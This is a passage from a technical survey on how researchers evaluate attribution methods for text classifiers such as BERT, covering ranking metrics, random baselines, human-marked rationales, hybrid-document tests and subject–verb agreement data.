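Precision at *k* is the share of marked words among the *k* highest-scoring ones. The example method ranks the words in the order "He", "loves", "his", "dog". Its top two contain one marked word, so precision at 2 is 0.5. Bastings and colleagues set *k* to the number of tokens they planted, and the "rank accuracy" of Arras, Osman and Samek is the same measure for pixels. With this *k*, a perfect ranking always scores 1. The order of words below the top *k* doesn't affect the score, so it makes no difference whether "his" comes third or last.

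Mean rank measures how far down the ranking one has to go to find all the marked words, averaged over texts. Lower is better. In the example, the second marked word is in third place, so the rank is 3, and the best possible rank is 2. Missing a marked word raises the rank. In the version where "his" scores zero, the rank rises to 4, although mass accuracy and precision at 2 stay the same.

The difference grows with the length of the text. Bastings and colleagues compared two gradient methods on a toxic-comment classifier built on an older type of network than BERT. One method had a precision of 0.56 and a mean rank of 13, and the other had a precision of 0.60 and a mean rank of 21. The method with slightly better precision was therefore worse for a developer who needed to find both planted tokens.

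Average precision is a compromise between the two. It takes the precision at the position of each marked word and averages the results:

AP = (1/|*G*|) Σ_{*i* in *G*} (number of marked words in the top *r*ᵢ) / *r*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the rank of word *i* and |*G*| is the number of marked words. "He" is in first place, where precision is 1/1, and "his" is in third place, where it is 2/3. The average is 0.83. If "his" dropped to last place, the average would be (1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75, so missing a marked word lowers average precision only mildly. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the mean of average precision over all texts to compare attributions with words that people highlighted.

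Many researchers report the same quantity under the name AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall is the share of marked words that a selection contains. To draw the curve, one lowers a threshold through the scores and plots precision against recall at each point. Average precision measures this area in steps. Software that joins the points with straight lines gets 0.79 for the example instead of 0.83, so two programs can give slightly different values for the same ranking.

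Precision, rank and average precision depend only on the order of the scores. A method that gave the four words (0.97, 0.02, 0.006, 0.004) would match the example method on all three, but its mass accuracy would be 0.98 instead of 0.65.

### Metrics that need a cut-off

Human annotators either mark a word or leave it unmarked, and some metrics first turn the attribution into the same yes-or-no selection. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven datasets with human rationales, defines two such metrics that are still commonly used. Dhaini and colleagues include both in their 2025 toolkit, along with AUPRC.

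Token F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). It uses both because selecting every word would give perfect recall. IOU F1 compares stretches of adjacent words instead of single words. The overlap (IOU, intersection over union) between a selected stretch and a marked one is the number of words in both divided by the number of words in either. A selected stretch counts as a match if its overlap with a marked stretch is above 0.5, and F1 is computed from the matches. Attanasio and colleagues skip the matching and report the overlap between all selected and all marked words, so "IOU" in a table can refer to either calculation.

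The results depend heavily on how many words the experimenter selects.

| Selected words | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Plain overlap | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| He loves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| He loves his | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 |

Selecting a third word raises token F1 to its highest value, because the selection now includes both marked words. IOU F1 is zero for the same selection, because "He loves his" is a single stretch of three words whose overlap with either marked word is only 1/3. IOU F1 works for annotations of phrases or sentences, where being a word or two off at the edges shouldn't matter, but it is a poor fit for scattered single words.

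Attanasio and colleagues select the same number of words in every text, equal to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset, but leave out any with negative scores. This can make a perfect score impossible. If the average were three, even a method that ranked "He" and "his" first and second would have to select a third word, and its token F1 would be 0.80, the same as the example method's.

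Because F1 depends on the cut-off, *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) treats it as a lower bound on how well an attribution agrees with people, and AUPRC as an upper bound that assumes the best cut-off. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it doesn't always hold. If the marked words ranked second and third out of four, average precision would be 0.58, but selecting the top three words would give a token F1 of 0.80.

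### What random scores would get

A mass accuracy of 0.65 is easier to interpret next to the score of a method that uses no information about the classifier. Wilming and colleagues use random scores between 0 and 1 as this baseline. Random scores favour no position, so each of *n* positions receives 1/*n* of the total on average, and the expected mass accuracy is the fraction of positions that are marked. For "He loves his dog", where two of the four words are marked, it is 0.5.

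The table gives the random baseline for each metric, which is the metric's average over all possible orders of the four words. Metrics with a cut-off use the top two words.

| Metric | Example method | Random scores | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision at 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Rank | 3 | 3.33 | 2 |
| Average precision | 0.83 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Token F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
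| Plain overlap | 0.33 | 0.39 | 1 |
| IOU F1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The example method beats chance on three metrics, equals it on two and falls below it on two. Chance alone would produce more than two thirds of its average precision of 0.83, which looks like its best result.

The random baseline depends on the share of words that are marked, so raw scores aren't comparable between texts with different shares. In "She touches the heart of her Aunt", one version of Wilming and colleagues' data marks only "She" and "her", which refer to the subject, and another also marks "Aunt". Not counting the full stop, the baseline is 2/7 = 0.29 in the first version and 3/7 = 0.43 in the second. A method could therefore score higher on the second version without being any better at finding the marked words.

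Text length has a similar effect on mean rank. In Bastings and colleagues' tests, a random ranking needed about 16 tokens to cover two planted tokens in short film reviews, and about 161 in reviews roughly ten times as long. A mean rank of 16 is therefore no better than chance on the short reviews but much better than chance on the long ones. In one case reported by Zhou and colleagues, attention weights put 8.6% of their total on the words that decided the label, which is close to chance because those words made up 7.9% of the text.

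Splitting words into tokens also changes the baseline. If the experimenter draws a random score for each token and then adds up the scores within each word, a word with more tokens gets a larger share of the total. Splitting "loves" into two tokens lowers the baseline in the example from 2/4 to 2/5. The correct baseline is then the fraction of tokens that are marked, even though the final scores are for words.

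Different ways of comparing a score with its baseline can rank results differently. Suppose a method has a mass accuracy of 0.30 on a second text, where one word in 20 is marked. The baseline is 0.05, so the score is six times chance, compared with 1.3 times for the example. As a fraction of the distance from chance to a perfect score, (MA − *b*)/(1 − *b*) with *b* as the baseline, the result is 0.26 for the second text and 0.30 for the example, which puts the example slightly ahead.

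### Relative mass accuracy

Wilming and colleagues also want to know how training a classifier changes the accuracy of its explanations. For this they use relative mass accuracy, the ratio

RMA = MA / MA_baseline

The baseline here is the same attribution method's mass accuracy on pre-trained BERT before any training on the task, not the mass accuracy of random scores. The trained model's mass accuracy is divided by this baseline, so a value of 1.5 means that the share of total attribution on marked words is 1.5 times as large as it was before that training. Both mass accuracies come from the same texts, which removes some of the effect of the proportion of words that are marked.

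Dividing by a low baseline can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a method's mass accuracy on "He loves his dog" rises from 0.20 before training to 0.40 after it. Its relative mass accuracy is 2, even though 0.40 is still lower than random scores would give. A second method that rises from 0.60 to 0.90 has a relative mass accuracy of only 1.5, although it is better both before and after training. Its ratio couldn't exceed 1.67 (1/0.60), because mass accuracy can't exceed 1.

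Averaging ratios makes this worse. If mass accuracy rises from 0.05 to 0.30 on one sentence and stays at 0.60 on another, the mean of the two ratios is 3.5, almost entirely because of the first sentence's small starting value. Dividing the average after training by the average before it gives 1.38. To judge such a ratio, readers also need the plain mass accuracy and the random baseline for the same texts.

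## Human-marked rationales as ground truth

The most direct way to get ground truth is to ask people to mark the parts of a text that justify its label. Experimenters compare attribution scores with these marked parts, called rationales. The comparison measures plausibility, but researchers also use it as a general test of attribution methods, partly because rationale datasets already exist for many tasks.

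### What annotators mark

ERASER, whose F1 metrics appeared in the previous section, collects seven such datasets in a common format. DeYoung and colleagues took most of the marks from earlier projects and added some of their own. The table's last column gives the share of training text that annotators marked.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Unit marked | Tokens per document | Share marked |
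|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome in a clinical trial | passages | 4,761 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | the answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | passages | 3,583 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | whether a review is positive or negative | phrases | 774 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | whether a text supports or refutes a claim | sentences | 327 | 20.0% |
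| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer to a question is true | sentences | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | which of five answers to a common-sense question is right | phrases | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | words | 16 | 27.3% |

Whether annotators mark words or whole sentences matters because attribution methods score single words. If a whole sentence is marked, even words like "the" and "of" count as ground truth, so a method that highlights only the deciding word misses most of it. In e-SNLI, annotators marked individual words, but the instructions constrained their choices. For a contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence, and for a neutral pair they could mark words only in the second. If a classifier recognised a neutral pair by a word in the first sentence, an attribution that correctly highlighted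 that word would count as an error.

Many rationales are also incomplete. An annotator may stop after finding one damning phrase in a film review, because that phrase is enough to justify the label. The original marks cover 7.5% of the text in the validation reviews, while the marks in 50 reviews for which DeYoung and colleagues asked for all the evidence cover 19.1%. For the clinical trials, the share rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. A method tested against the original marks therefore loses points for highlighting phrases that a more thorough annotator would have marked.

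Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, collected word-level marks for about 20,000 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the label was hateful or offensive, two or three people marked the words that justified it. They marked 5.5 words on average, in posts of about 23 tokens, but often chose different words. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, put the annotators' agreement at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

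*HateXplain* also shows how a method might score well without using the classifier. The three most common content words in the rationales for offensive posts occur in 47% of those posts, so a fixed list of insults would probably match the annotators' rationales quite often.

Many texts contain several separate reasons for the same label, and a classifier needs only one of them. In *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) therefore had annotators sort the marked words into sets, each of which had to justify the label by itself and contain nothing superfluous. The annotators found three such sets in a review that praises a film's "fresh dialogue, energetic music, and good-natured spunk". The researchers compare each attribution with the set it matches best, so a method doesn't lose points because the classifier relied on the music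 and ignored the dialogue.

Wang and colleagues built datasets of this kind in English and Chinese for sentiment analysis, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and reading comprehension. They also checked whether the marked words were enough for a classifier. A RoBERTa classifier labelled 93.8% of the English sentiment texts correctly from the full text and 92.4% from the marked words alone. This shows that the marked words are enough for the classifier to label most of the texts, but not that it relies on them when it has the full text.

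### Agreement and faithfulness in the early tests

DeYoung and colleagues tested agreement with human rationales separately from faithfulness. For the five datasets with shorter documents, they fed BERT's output into an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, and added a single attention layer on top. The attention scores below come from that added layer, not from BERT's own 144 attention heads. They measured agreement as the area under the precision–recall curve. For comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, they deleted the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the resulting drops in the label's probability.

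| Dataset | Agreement: attention | LIME | Random | Comprehensiveness: attention | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

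Attention agrees with the annotators better than LIME does on three of the five datasets, but LIME has higher comprehensiveness on all five. The plain gradient usually falls between them. The conflict is clearest on CoS-E, where deleting LIME's top words lowers the probability three times as much as deleting random words, yet LIME agrees with the annotators less than random scores do. Even allowing for the usual doubts about deletion tests, the words that affected this classifier's predictions were apparently not the ones people marked.

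On the two datasets with long documents, DeYoung and colleagues replaced BERT with simpler word vectors, and attention appears to score far higher than the alternatives. On Evidence Inference it scores 0.506, against 0.014 for random scores. However, deleting the words with the highest attention scores had almost no effect on the model's output, and the 0.506 may be an artefact. If attention gave every token the same score, the precision–recall curve would have only two points, and software that joined them with a straight line would calculate the area under it as (1 + 0.014)/2 = 0.507.

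HateXplain reports less dramatic results. For an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT, agreement with the human rationales was 0.778 for attention and 0.747 for LIME, and their comprehensiveness was almost equal. In one hateful post, LIME's top words for BERT included several that the annotators had marked, but BERT had labelled the post offensive rather than hateful. An explanation can therefore match the human rationale well even when the model predicts the wrong label.

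### The 2020 comparison that favoured gradients

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) ran a much broader comparison in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They used e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and a set of tweets labelled by sentiment. Their classifiers were BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words. They trained each classifier five times and also kept five untrained copies with random weights.

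They tested three methods described in earlier sections (the gradient, gradient × input and guided backpropagation), each with the L2 norm and with the mean. They also tested LIME; occlusion, which blanks out one token at a time; and Shapley sampling, which estimates SHAP's averages from a random sample of word combinations. The table gives the mean average precision against the human marks for BERT.

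| Method | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.615 | 0.188 | 0.726 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 norm | 0.615 | 0.189 | 0.726 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 |
| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |

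Gradient × input with the L2 norm ranks first on all three datasets. The usual form of the method sums the products instead of taking their norm. Summing ranks tokens exactly as averaging does, and averaging did poorly. Guided backpropagation adds little independent evidence because its results are almost identical to the plain gradient's, as expected in a network without ReLU units.

The tweets have the highest scores mainly because annotators marked about half of each tweet, which raises the random baseline. If scores are rescaled so that the random baseline is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the best method scores 0.47 on both the tweets and e-SNLI, but only 0.12 on the film reviews.

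Atanasova and colleagues measured four other properties. To test faithfulness, they masked more and more of the top-scoring words and tracked the classifier's performance, so a lower average was better. For BERT on e-SNLI, gradient × input with the L2 norm averaged 37, LIME 48 and random scores 56. On the film reviews, no method was clearly better than random scores, which averaged 49.26 compared with 49.05 for the best method.

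The remaining three properties concern how well the scores reflect the classifier's confidence, and whether they stay similar when the network processes a text in a similar way. Atanasova and colleagues averaged all five properties and concluded that gradient methods did best overall, because a gradient method came first or second on this average for every combination of classifier and dataset. LIME still came first in two of the nine combinations, including BERT on e-SNLI.

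They also suggest that more accurate classifiers agree better with human annotators, but their figures only partly support this. On the tweets, the CNN had the highest agreement, at 0.816, although it was less accurate than BERT. On e-SNLI, the LSTM was more accurate than the CNN but agreed less with the annotators.

### Newer results on fine-tuned encoders

Later tests have not confirmed that gradient methods agree best with people. Wang and colleagues had already found an exception in 2022. On English sentiment with RoBERTa-base, LIME had a token F1 of 41.5, compared with 37.4 for integrated gradients and 33.2 for attention. On question pairs, attention scored highest at 66.5, followed by LIME at 58.7 and integrated gradients at 52.9. The integrated gradients score is close to chance, which is about 50 here because annotators marked half of the words and the experimenters selected the same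 share.

In 2025, Dhaini and colleagues returned to the film reviews and tested eight methods, five of them based on gradients, on a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa. SHAP agreed best with the human marks, a measure on which gradient methods had previously led. DeepLift, which they class as a gradient method, had the best overall results on faithfulness, so gradient methods kept their lead there.

In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used BERT classifiers and 50 texts from each of three datasets: HateXplain, film-review sentences, and sentences that the classifier judged for grammar. They kept only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. Their metric, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random scoring would give 0.5. They also tested a new variant of LIME, in which a large language model fills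 the gaps left by removed words so that the altered copies remain fluent.

The new variant scored highest on all three datasets. On the film-review sentences it reached 0.681, against 0.665 for integrated gradients, a small difference for a sample of 50 texts. Its score was 34% higher than ordinary LIME's, which puts LIME at about 0.51, hardly better than chance. On the grammar task, the new variant scored 0.598 and integrated gradients 0.540. The same calculation puts LIME at only about 0.25 there.

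A score that far below 0.5 is odd. Reversing the signs of LIME's attributions would raise it to 0.75, higher than any other method's score in the comparison. This suggests a problem with the signs, such as computing attributions for the wrong label, rather than a failure to find any signal.

Neither test exactly repeats the one from 2020. Dhaini and colleagues changed the classifier and the SHAP variant, and Mihaila and colleagues' only gradient method, integrated gradients, was not in the 2020 comparison. But together the two tests show that gradient methods do not always agree best with human rationales on fine-tuned encoders. The ranking of methods may also depend on the dataset. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to match human rationales and found that attention agreed best on English posts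 and LIME agreed best on posts mixing Hindi and English.

### When the classifier uses unmarked words

All these rankings assume that the classifier relies on the marked words, but it can reach the right label from words that no annotator marked. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, tested this without an attribution method. They built a BERT classifier that reads each sentence of a document separately, together with the question, and bases its prediction on just one of them. They therefore know which sentence the model used.

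On MultiRC, where every rationale has at least two sentences, this classifier was right 66.8% of the time, almost as often as an ordinary BERT given the whole document (67.7%). Yet on average, humans had marked only 35% of the sentences it chose, although this share varied widely between training runs. In the best run, the classifier chose a marked sentence for 79% of its correct "true" predictions but only 36% of its correct "false" ones.

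Glockner and colleagues then tested an ordinary BERT on documents with all the marked sentences deleted. It still recognised 81.8% of the false answers, but only 28.4% of the true ones. The classifier seems to predict "false" unless it detects support for the proposed answer. No word in the document represents missing support, so even a perfectly faithful attribution would have nothing to highlight that matched the rationale.

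The model may also rely on rather shallow cues to identify support. Glockner and colleagues built a tiny classifier whose only inputs were the number of words a sentence shared with the question and with the proposed answer. Its F1 on the test set was 58, compared with 67 for BERT and 36 for always predicting the more common label.

The problem is smaller on FEVER, where the one-sentence classifier matched BERT's accuracy of 90% and annotators had marked about 80% of the sentences it chose. But the annotators marked only sentences in the document, and some phrases in the claim are also a strong clue to the label. On a test set where such phrases no longer predict the label, BERT's F1 fell from 90 to 64.5. A correct attribution for the original claims might well highlight the claim, which has no marks in the ground truth.

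Film reviews are also complicated by often containing evidence for both labels. In one negative review, four sentences in a row praise the scenes and the actors before one that reads "the film ultimately fails". Annotators marked only a phrase in that last sentence. The praise almost certainly pulls a sentiment classifier towards the wrong label. If the experimenter takes absolute values of the attributions, a method that correctly reports this influence scores lower because the praise is unmarked.

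### Is it the model, the method or the marks?

Low agreement can therefore have three causes: the classifier relies on other words, the attribution method misidentifies the words the classifier relies on, or the annotators marked the wrong words or too few. A single score can't distinguish these causes, but some comparisons narrow them down.

Running several attribution methods on the same classifier and texts keeps the classifier and the human marks constant, so any difference in agreement with the marks must come from the methods. For BERT on e-SNLI, agreement ranged from 0.356 to 0.624. Such a difference doesn't show which method is right about the classifier, because the one with lower agreement may be correctly identifying unmarked words that the classifier uses.

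One way to test whether a classifier relies on the marked words is to remove them and see whether it still gives the same label, as Glockner and colleagues did. If the label stays the same, those words aren't necessary for it, although the classifier may still use them when they are present.

The annotations also need checking. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a review of 597 HateXplain posts that a classifier had apparently misclassified. Two researchers judged that 335 had problematic labels, such as "normal" for posts with insults aimed at a group. The review covered labels rather than marked words, but a wrong label also affects the rationale, because HateXplain has no rationales for normal posts.

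High agreement is also hard to interpret, as Atanasova and colleagues' results for untrained networks show. On e-SNLI, the gradient method's agreement was 0.502 for a trained LSTM and 0.410 for an untrained one, while random scores had an agreement of 0.297. More than half of the method's lead over chance was therefore present without any training. This didn't happen with BERT, where the gradient methods fell to chance or below when the weights were random. Testing an untrained network takes little effort, and it guards against crediting a method for highlights that have little to do with what the classifier learned.

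### What an agreement score can support

One defense of agreement scores is that explanations are for people. A moderator reviewing a flagged post can quickly check a highlighted insult, but can do little with scores scattered over commas and prepositions. Atanasova and colleagues argue similarly, assuming that users will find explanations with higher agreement easier to understand, but they did not test this. Dhaini and colleagues ran a user study, but its 20 participants rated the software rather than the usefulness of explanations that match human marks.

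The argument is still reasonable for some purposes. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) treats agreement as a goal separate from faithfulness and uses HateXplain to study whether agreement is equally high for posts about different groups. If the highlights match human judgement for posts about one religion but not another, moderators have a worse tool for protecting the second group, whatever the classifier relied on.

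But even when agreement is high, there is still a danger that people will trust an explanation because it looks sensible, as the judge does in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) raises the same concern about classifiers of legal documents.

Improving agreement with human rationales will not necessarily improve faithfulness either. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) finds no consistent relationship between agreement and how well a circuit, a small part of the network, preserves the behaviour of the whole. The RoBERTa classifiers had some of the highest agreement but often did poorly on the circuit test, while several BERT classifiers showed the opposite pattern.

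By itself, an agreement score measures only how much a method's highlights overlap with what the annotators marked on a particular dataset. If there is separate evidence that the method is faithful to the classifier, low agreement also indicates that the classifier is using words that people would not accept as reasons, which a developer would want to know.

Without such evidence, choosing a method by its agreement with annotators can lead a developer to the wrong one. Suppose that, in the earlier review that calls the plot dull and ends with "3 out of 10", the classifier uses only the rating, while the annotators marked only "dull". A method that highlights only the rating gets an agreement score of zero, and one that highlights only "dull" gets a perfect score. A developer who chose the higher-scoring method would not see that the classifier relies on the rating.

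## Tasks whose definition fixes the relevant text

An experimenter can do without annotators by choosing a task whose definition fixes where the evidence is. For example, to tell whether a passage answers a question, a classifier presumably has to find the answer, and question-answering datasets record where the answer is. The evaluation still depends on the assumption that the classifier uses that evidence.

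### Question answering turned into classification

SQuAD 2.0 is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Some of the questions have an answer in the passage and some don't. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *QUACKIE*, turn it into a classification task by asking only whether the passage *C* contains an answer to the question *Q*:

*g*(*C*) = 1 if *f*(*Q*, *C*) ≠ ∅, and 0 otherwise

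Here *f* is a model that returns either an answer or nothing (∅). The question stays fixed, so the attribution method scores only the passage.

The ground truth is the whole sentence that contains the answer, because the answer alone would be too narrow. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the passage includes the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", a classifier can tell from the first five words that an answer follows, without using "Paris". To score a sentence, Rychener and colleagues either add up its token scores or take the highest one. They count how often the highest-scoring sentence is the one that contains the answer. They leave out passages that the classifier got wrong and passages without an answer. In the latter, no part of the text marks the answer's absence.

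They tested a RoBERTa classifier trained directly on the yes-or-no task and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. ALBERT was trained to extract answers, and they used it to calculate the probability that an answer exists. After filtering, 5,597 passages remained for RoBERTa and 5,066 for ALBERT, with 5.3 sentences on average. The table gives the percentage of passages in which each method picked the right sentence, based on summed token scores. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several copies of the input with random noise added.

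| Method | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 74.7 | 91.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 66.7 | 85.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 61.0 | 91.3 |
| LIME, 100 copies | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| SHAP, 100 copies | 54.9 | 65.9 |
| LIME, 10 copies | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| SHAP, 10 copies | 30.5 | 32.9 |
| Random scores | 24.6 | 25.4 |

The comparison puts LIME and SHAP at a disadvantage. LIME's default is 5,000 altered copies, which Rychener and colleagues expected to take close to 200 days on one graphics processor, and its scores were still rising steeply between 10 and 100 copies. The plain gradient's success is more surprising, because they describe summing each token's gradient over its coordinates. This ranks tokens in the same order as the mean, which did badly against human marks. But the software library Captum takes absolute values of gradients by default. If they used that setting, their sum was the L1 norm.

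The design assumes that the classifier needs the answer sentence to predict "yes". To check this, Rychener and colleagues deleted everything except that sentence, and the probability of "yes" fell by only 0.03 for RoBERTa and 0.04 for ALBERT. When they deleted the sentence and kept the rest, it fell by 0.62 and 0.70. The sentence is nearly always enough, but it isn't always necessary. RoBERTa's probabilities are almost all close to 0 or 1, so an average fall of 0.62 means that it still predicted "yes" for about 38% of the passages after the answer sentence was deleted. On a second test set, made of Reddit posts, the figure is about 46%. These passages may repeat the answer elsewhere, or the classifier may predict "yes" for any passage on the right subject. In either case, a method that highlights another sentence may correctly identify what the classifier used and still be marked wrong.

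The same team later tried a variant of LIME that removes whole sentences instead of words, in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020). With only 10 altered copies, it picked the right sentence in 88.6% of passages for RoBERTa and 90.5% for ALBERT. Rychener and colleagues explain that a passage has about 138 words but only five sentences, so ten copies cover far more of the possible combinations, and that a passage with a missing sentence looks more like normal text than one with random gaps. Another reason, which weakens the result, is that ten copies are enough to delete each of the five sentences once, so the method largely repeats the deletion check that supported the ground truth.

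An attribution can fall in the correct sentence but on the wrong words. If the whole sentence counts as ground truth, an attribution that puts all its weight on "of" in "The capital of France is Paris" gets full marks. In *GTX*, Ji, Xue and colleagues (2023) use a narrower ground truth, the answer words themselves, with a RoBERTa question-answering model. They report that the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all miss practically every answer token. This may be an artefact of the cut-off between highlighted and other tokens, which they set to maximise F1. They report an F1 of 0.81 for the gradient even though it found no answer tokens, which is possible only if the F1 also counts non-answer tokens correctly left unhighlighted. Since most tokens are not part of the answer, a cut-off chosen this way would tend to highlight almost nothing.

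### Mosaics and hybrid documents

Ordinary classification datasets can also supply ground truth if the experimenter joins texts with different labels. For example, if an input combines a sentence from a positive review with one from a negative review, the evidence for "positive" should be in the sentence from the positive review.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) introduced this design for text in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined them ten at a time and had a classifier label each of these hybrid documents. A method scored a hit if the word it ranked highest came from a text whose true label matched the prediction. One advantage over comparison with human annotations is that a method can also score a hit with a clue people didn't expect. For example, the surname "Kolstad"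 appears 13 times in their collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A classifier may well have learned it as a sign of that topic, but the human annotator didn't mark it.

Poerner and colleagues tested LSTMs, CNNs and similar networks, not transformers. On newsgroup posts, which have 20 possible topics, a random word was a hit about 21% of the time. The L2 norm of the gradient scored between 25% and 79%, depending on the network, while LIMSSE, a version of LIME that samples short stretches of text, scored 83% to 89%. On Yelp reviews, labelled positive or negative, the same gradient method scored 61% to 70%, no better than chance. Chance is high here because most of the ten sentences usually share the predicted label. Poerner and colleagues suspect that the norm fails because it never gives a negative score.

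Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, build the sign of the scores into the test. They adapted it from *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases with Mosaics* (2021), which uses grids of photographs. A text mosaic consists of two or four texts in random order with separators between them. Half have the target label and half have other labels, and the classifier must have labelled every one of them correctly when it read them separately. Positive scores should then fall on the target texts and negative scores on the others:

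TextFocus = (Σ_target *P* + Σ_other *M*) / Σ_all (*P* + *M*)

For each text, *P* is the sum of its positive scores and *M* is the sum of the absolute values of its negative scores, both divided by the number of tokens. Suppose a mosaic joins "The acting is superb" and "The plot is dull", and the target label is positive. If the first sentence's positive scores sum to 0.8 and its negative scores to −0.1, and the second sentence's sum to 0.2 and −0.5, TextFocus is (0.8 + 0.5)/1.6 = 0.81. Random scores would give about 0.5.

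The classifiers were three fine-tuned copies of DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT.

| Data | Mosaics | Integrated gradients | LIME | Other four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 1,746 | 0.918 | 0.902 | about 0.5 |
| Full film reviews | 7,014 | 0.830 | 0.852 | about 0.5 |
| Tweets with one of six emotions | 1,202 | 0.943 | 0.845 | about 0.5 |

The other four are the gradient, gradient × input, DeepLift and Gradient SHAP. Integrated gradients also fell to 0.51 with a randomly initialised model, so the method's high scores depend on what the classifier learned.

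Oddly, the gradient scores at chance here but near the top in *QUACKIE*. This is partly because Mariotti and colleagues average the signed gradient over its coordinates, though taking a norm instead probably wouldn't have helped. With two labels, "dull" lowers the positive score about as strongly as "superb" raises it, so even a perfectly faithful norm would divide its weight between the two sentences and score about 0.5. A norm can do well on a passage with one answer sentence because there is no such opposing evidence.

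Gradient SHAP's chance-level score is harder to explain. With a single baseline and enough random draws, the method should approach integrated gradients, which did well with every baseline that Mariotti and colleagues tried. The cause may be the noise that their version adds to the input, or it may be the software. The score of this one implementation is therefore weak evidence against the method itself.

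Both designs assume that a text's label applies to the evidence inside it. Mixed reviews break this assumption, as they do with human marks, so a method loses points for correctly reporting that a complaint in a positive review affected the classifier. This may be why integrated gradients scored lowest on full reviews, which have more room for mixed opinions than a single sentence. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that imperfect ground truth is still good enough to rank the methods. That is reasonable if the errors affect all methods alike, but less safe when one method ignores opposing evidence and another reports it.

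The assumption is weaker still when the label describes a property of the whole text. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, mix sentences by people and by ChatGPT, and test whether attributions for "human" or "machine" fall on sentences with that origin. SHAP scored as more faithful than LIME across this test and a deletion test. But a detector may also react to how well sentences fit together. In another of their experiments, swapping in random words made text look more human to the detectors, probably because it became less coherent. The mixed texts are incoherent too, so the reason for a "human" verdict could be the poor fit between sentences rather than anything within a single sentence.

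### Subject–verb agreement

Grammar can narrow the evidence down to a single word. In "The slogan on the posters is misleading", the verb is singular because "slogan" is. A language model choosing between "is" and "are" should rely on "slogan" and not on "posters", which is closer to the verb.

In February 2025, Arras and colleagues released a dataset of this kind made from Wikipedia sentences. They started with 29,985 sentences in which one to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number stand between the subject and the verb. They used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to identify each verb's subject, and discarded unclear cases and sentences whose verb BERT's tokenizer would split. This left 28,472 sentences for BERT, averaging 30 tokens. In 96.7% of them, the subject is a single token.

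BERT takes the sentence with the verb masked and produces a logit for each of the two verb forms. The attribution explains the difference between the logits, and only attributions for correct predictions are evaluated. The smaller BERT was correct 96.9% of the time and the larger one 97.4%. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, and the share of all positive attribution assigned to the subject.

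| Method | Smaller BERT: top two | Share on subject | Larger BERT: top two | Share on subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.260 | 0.641 | 0.224 |
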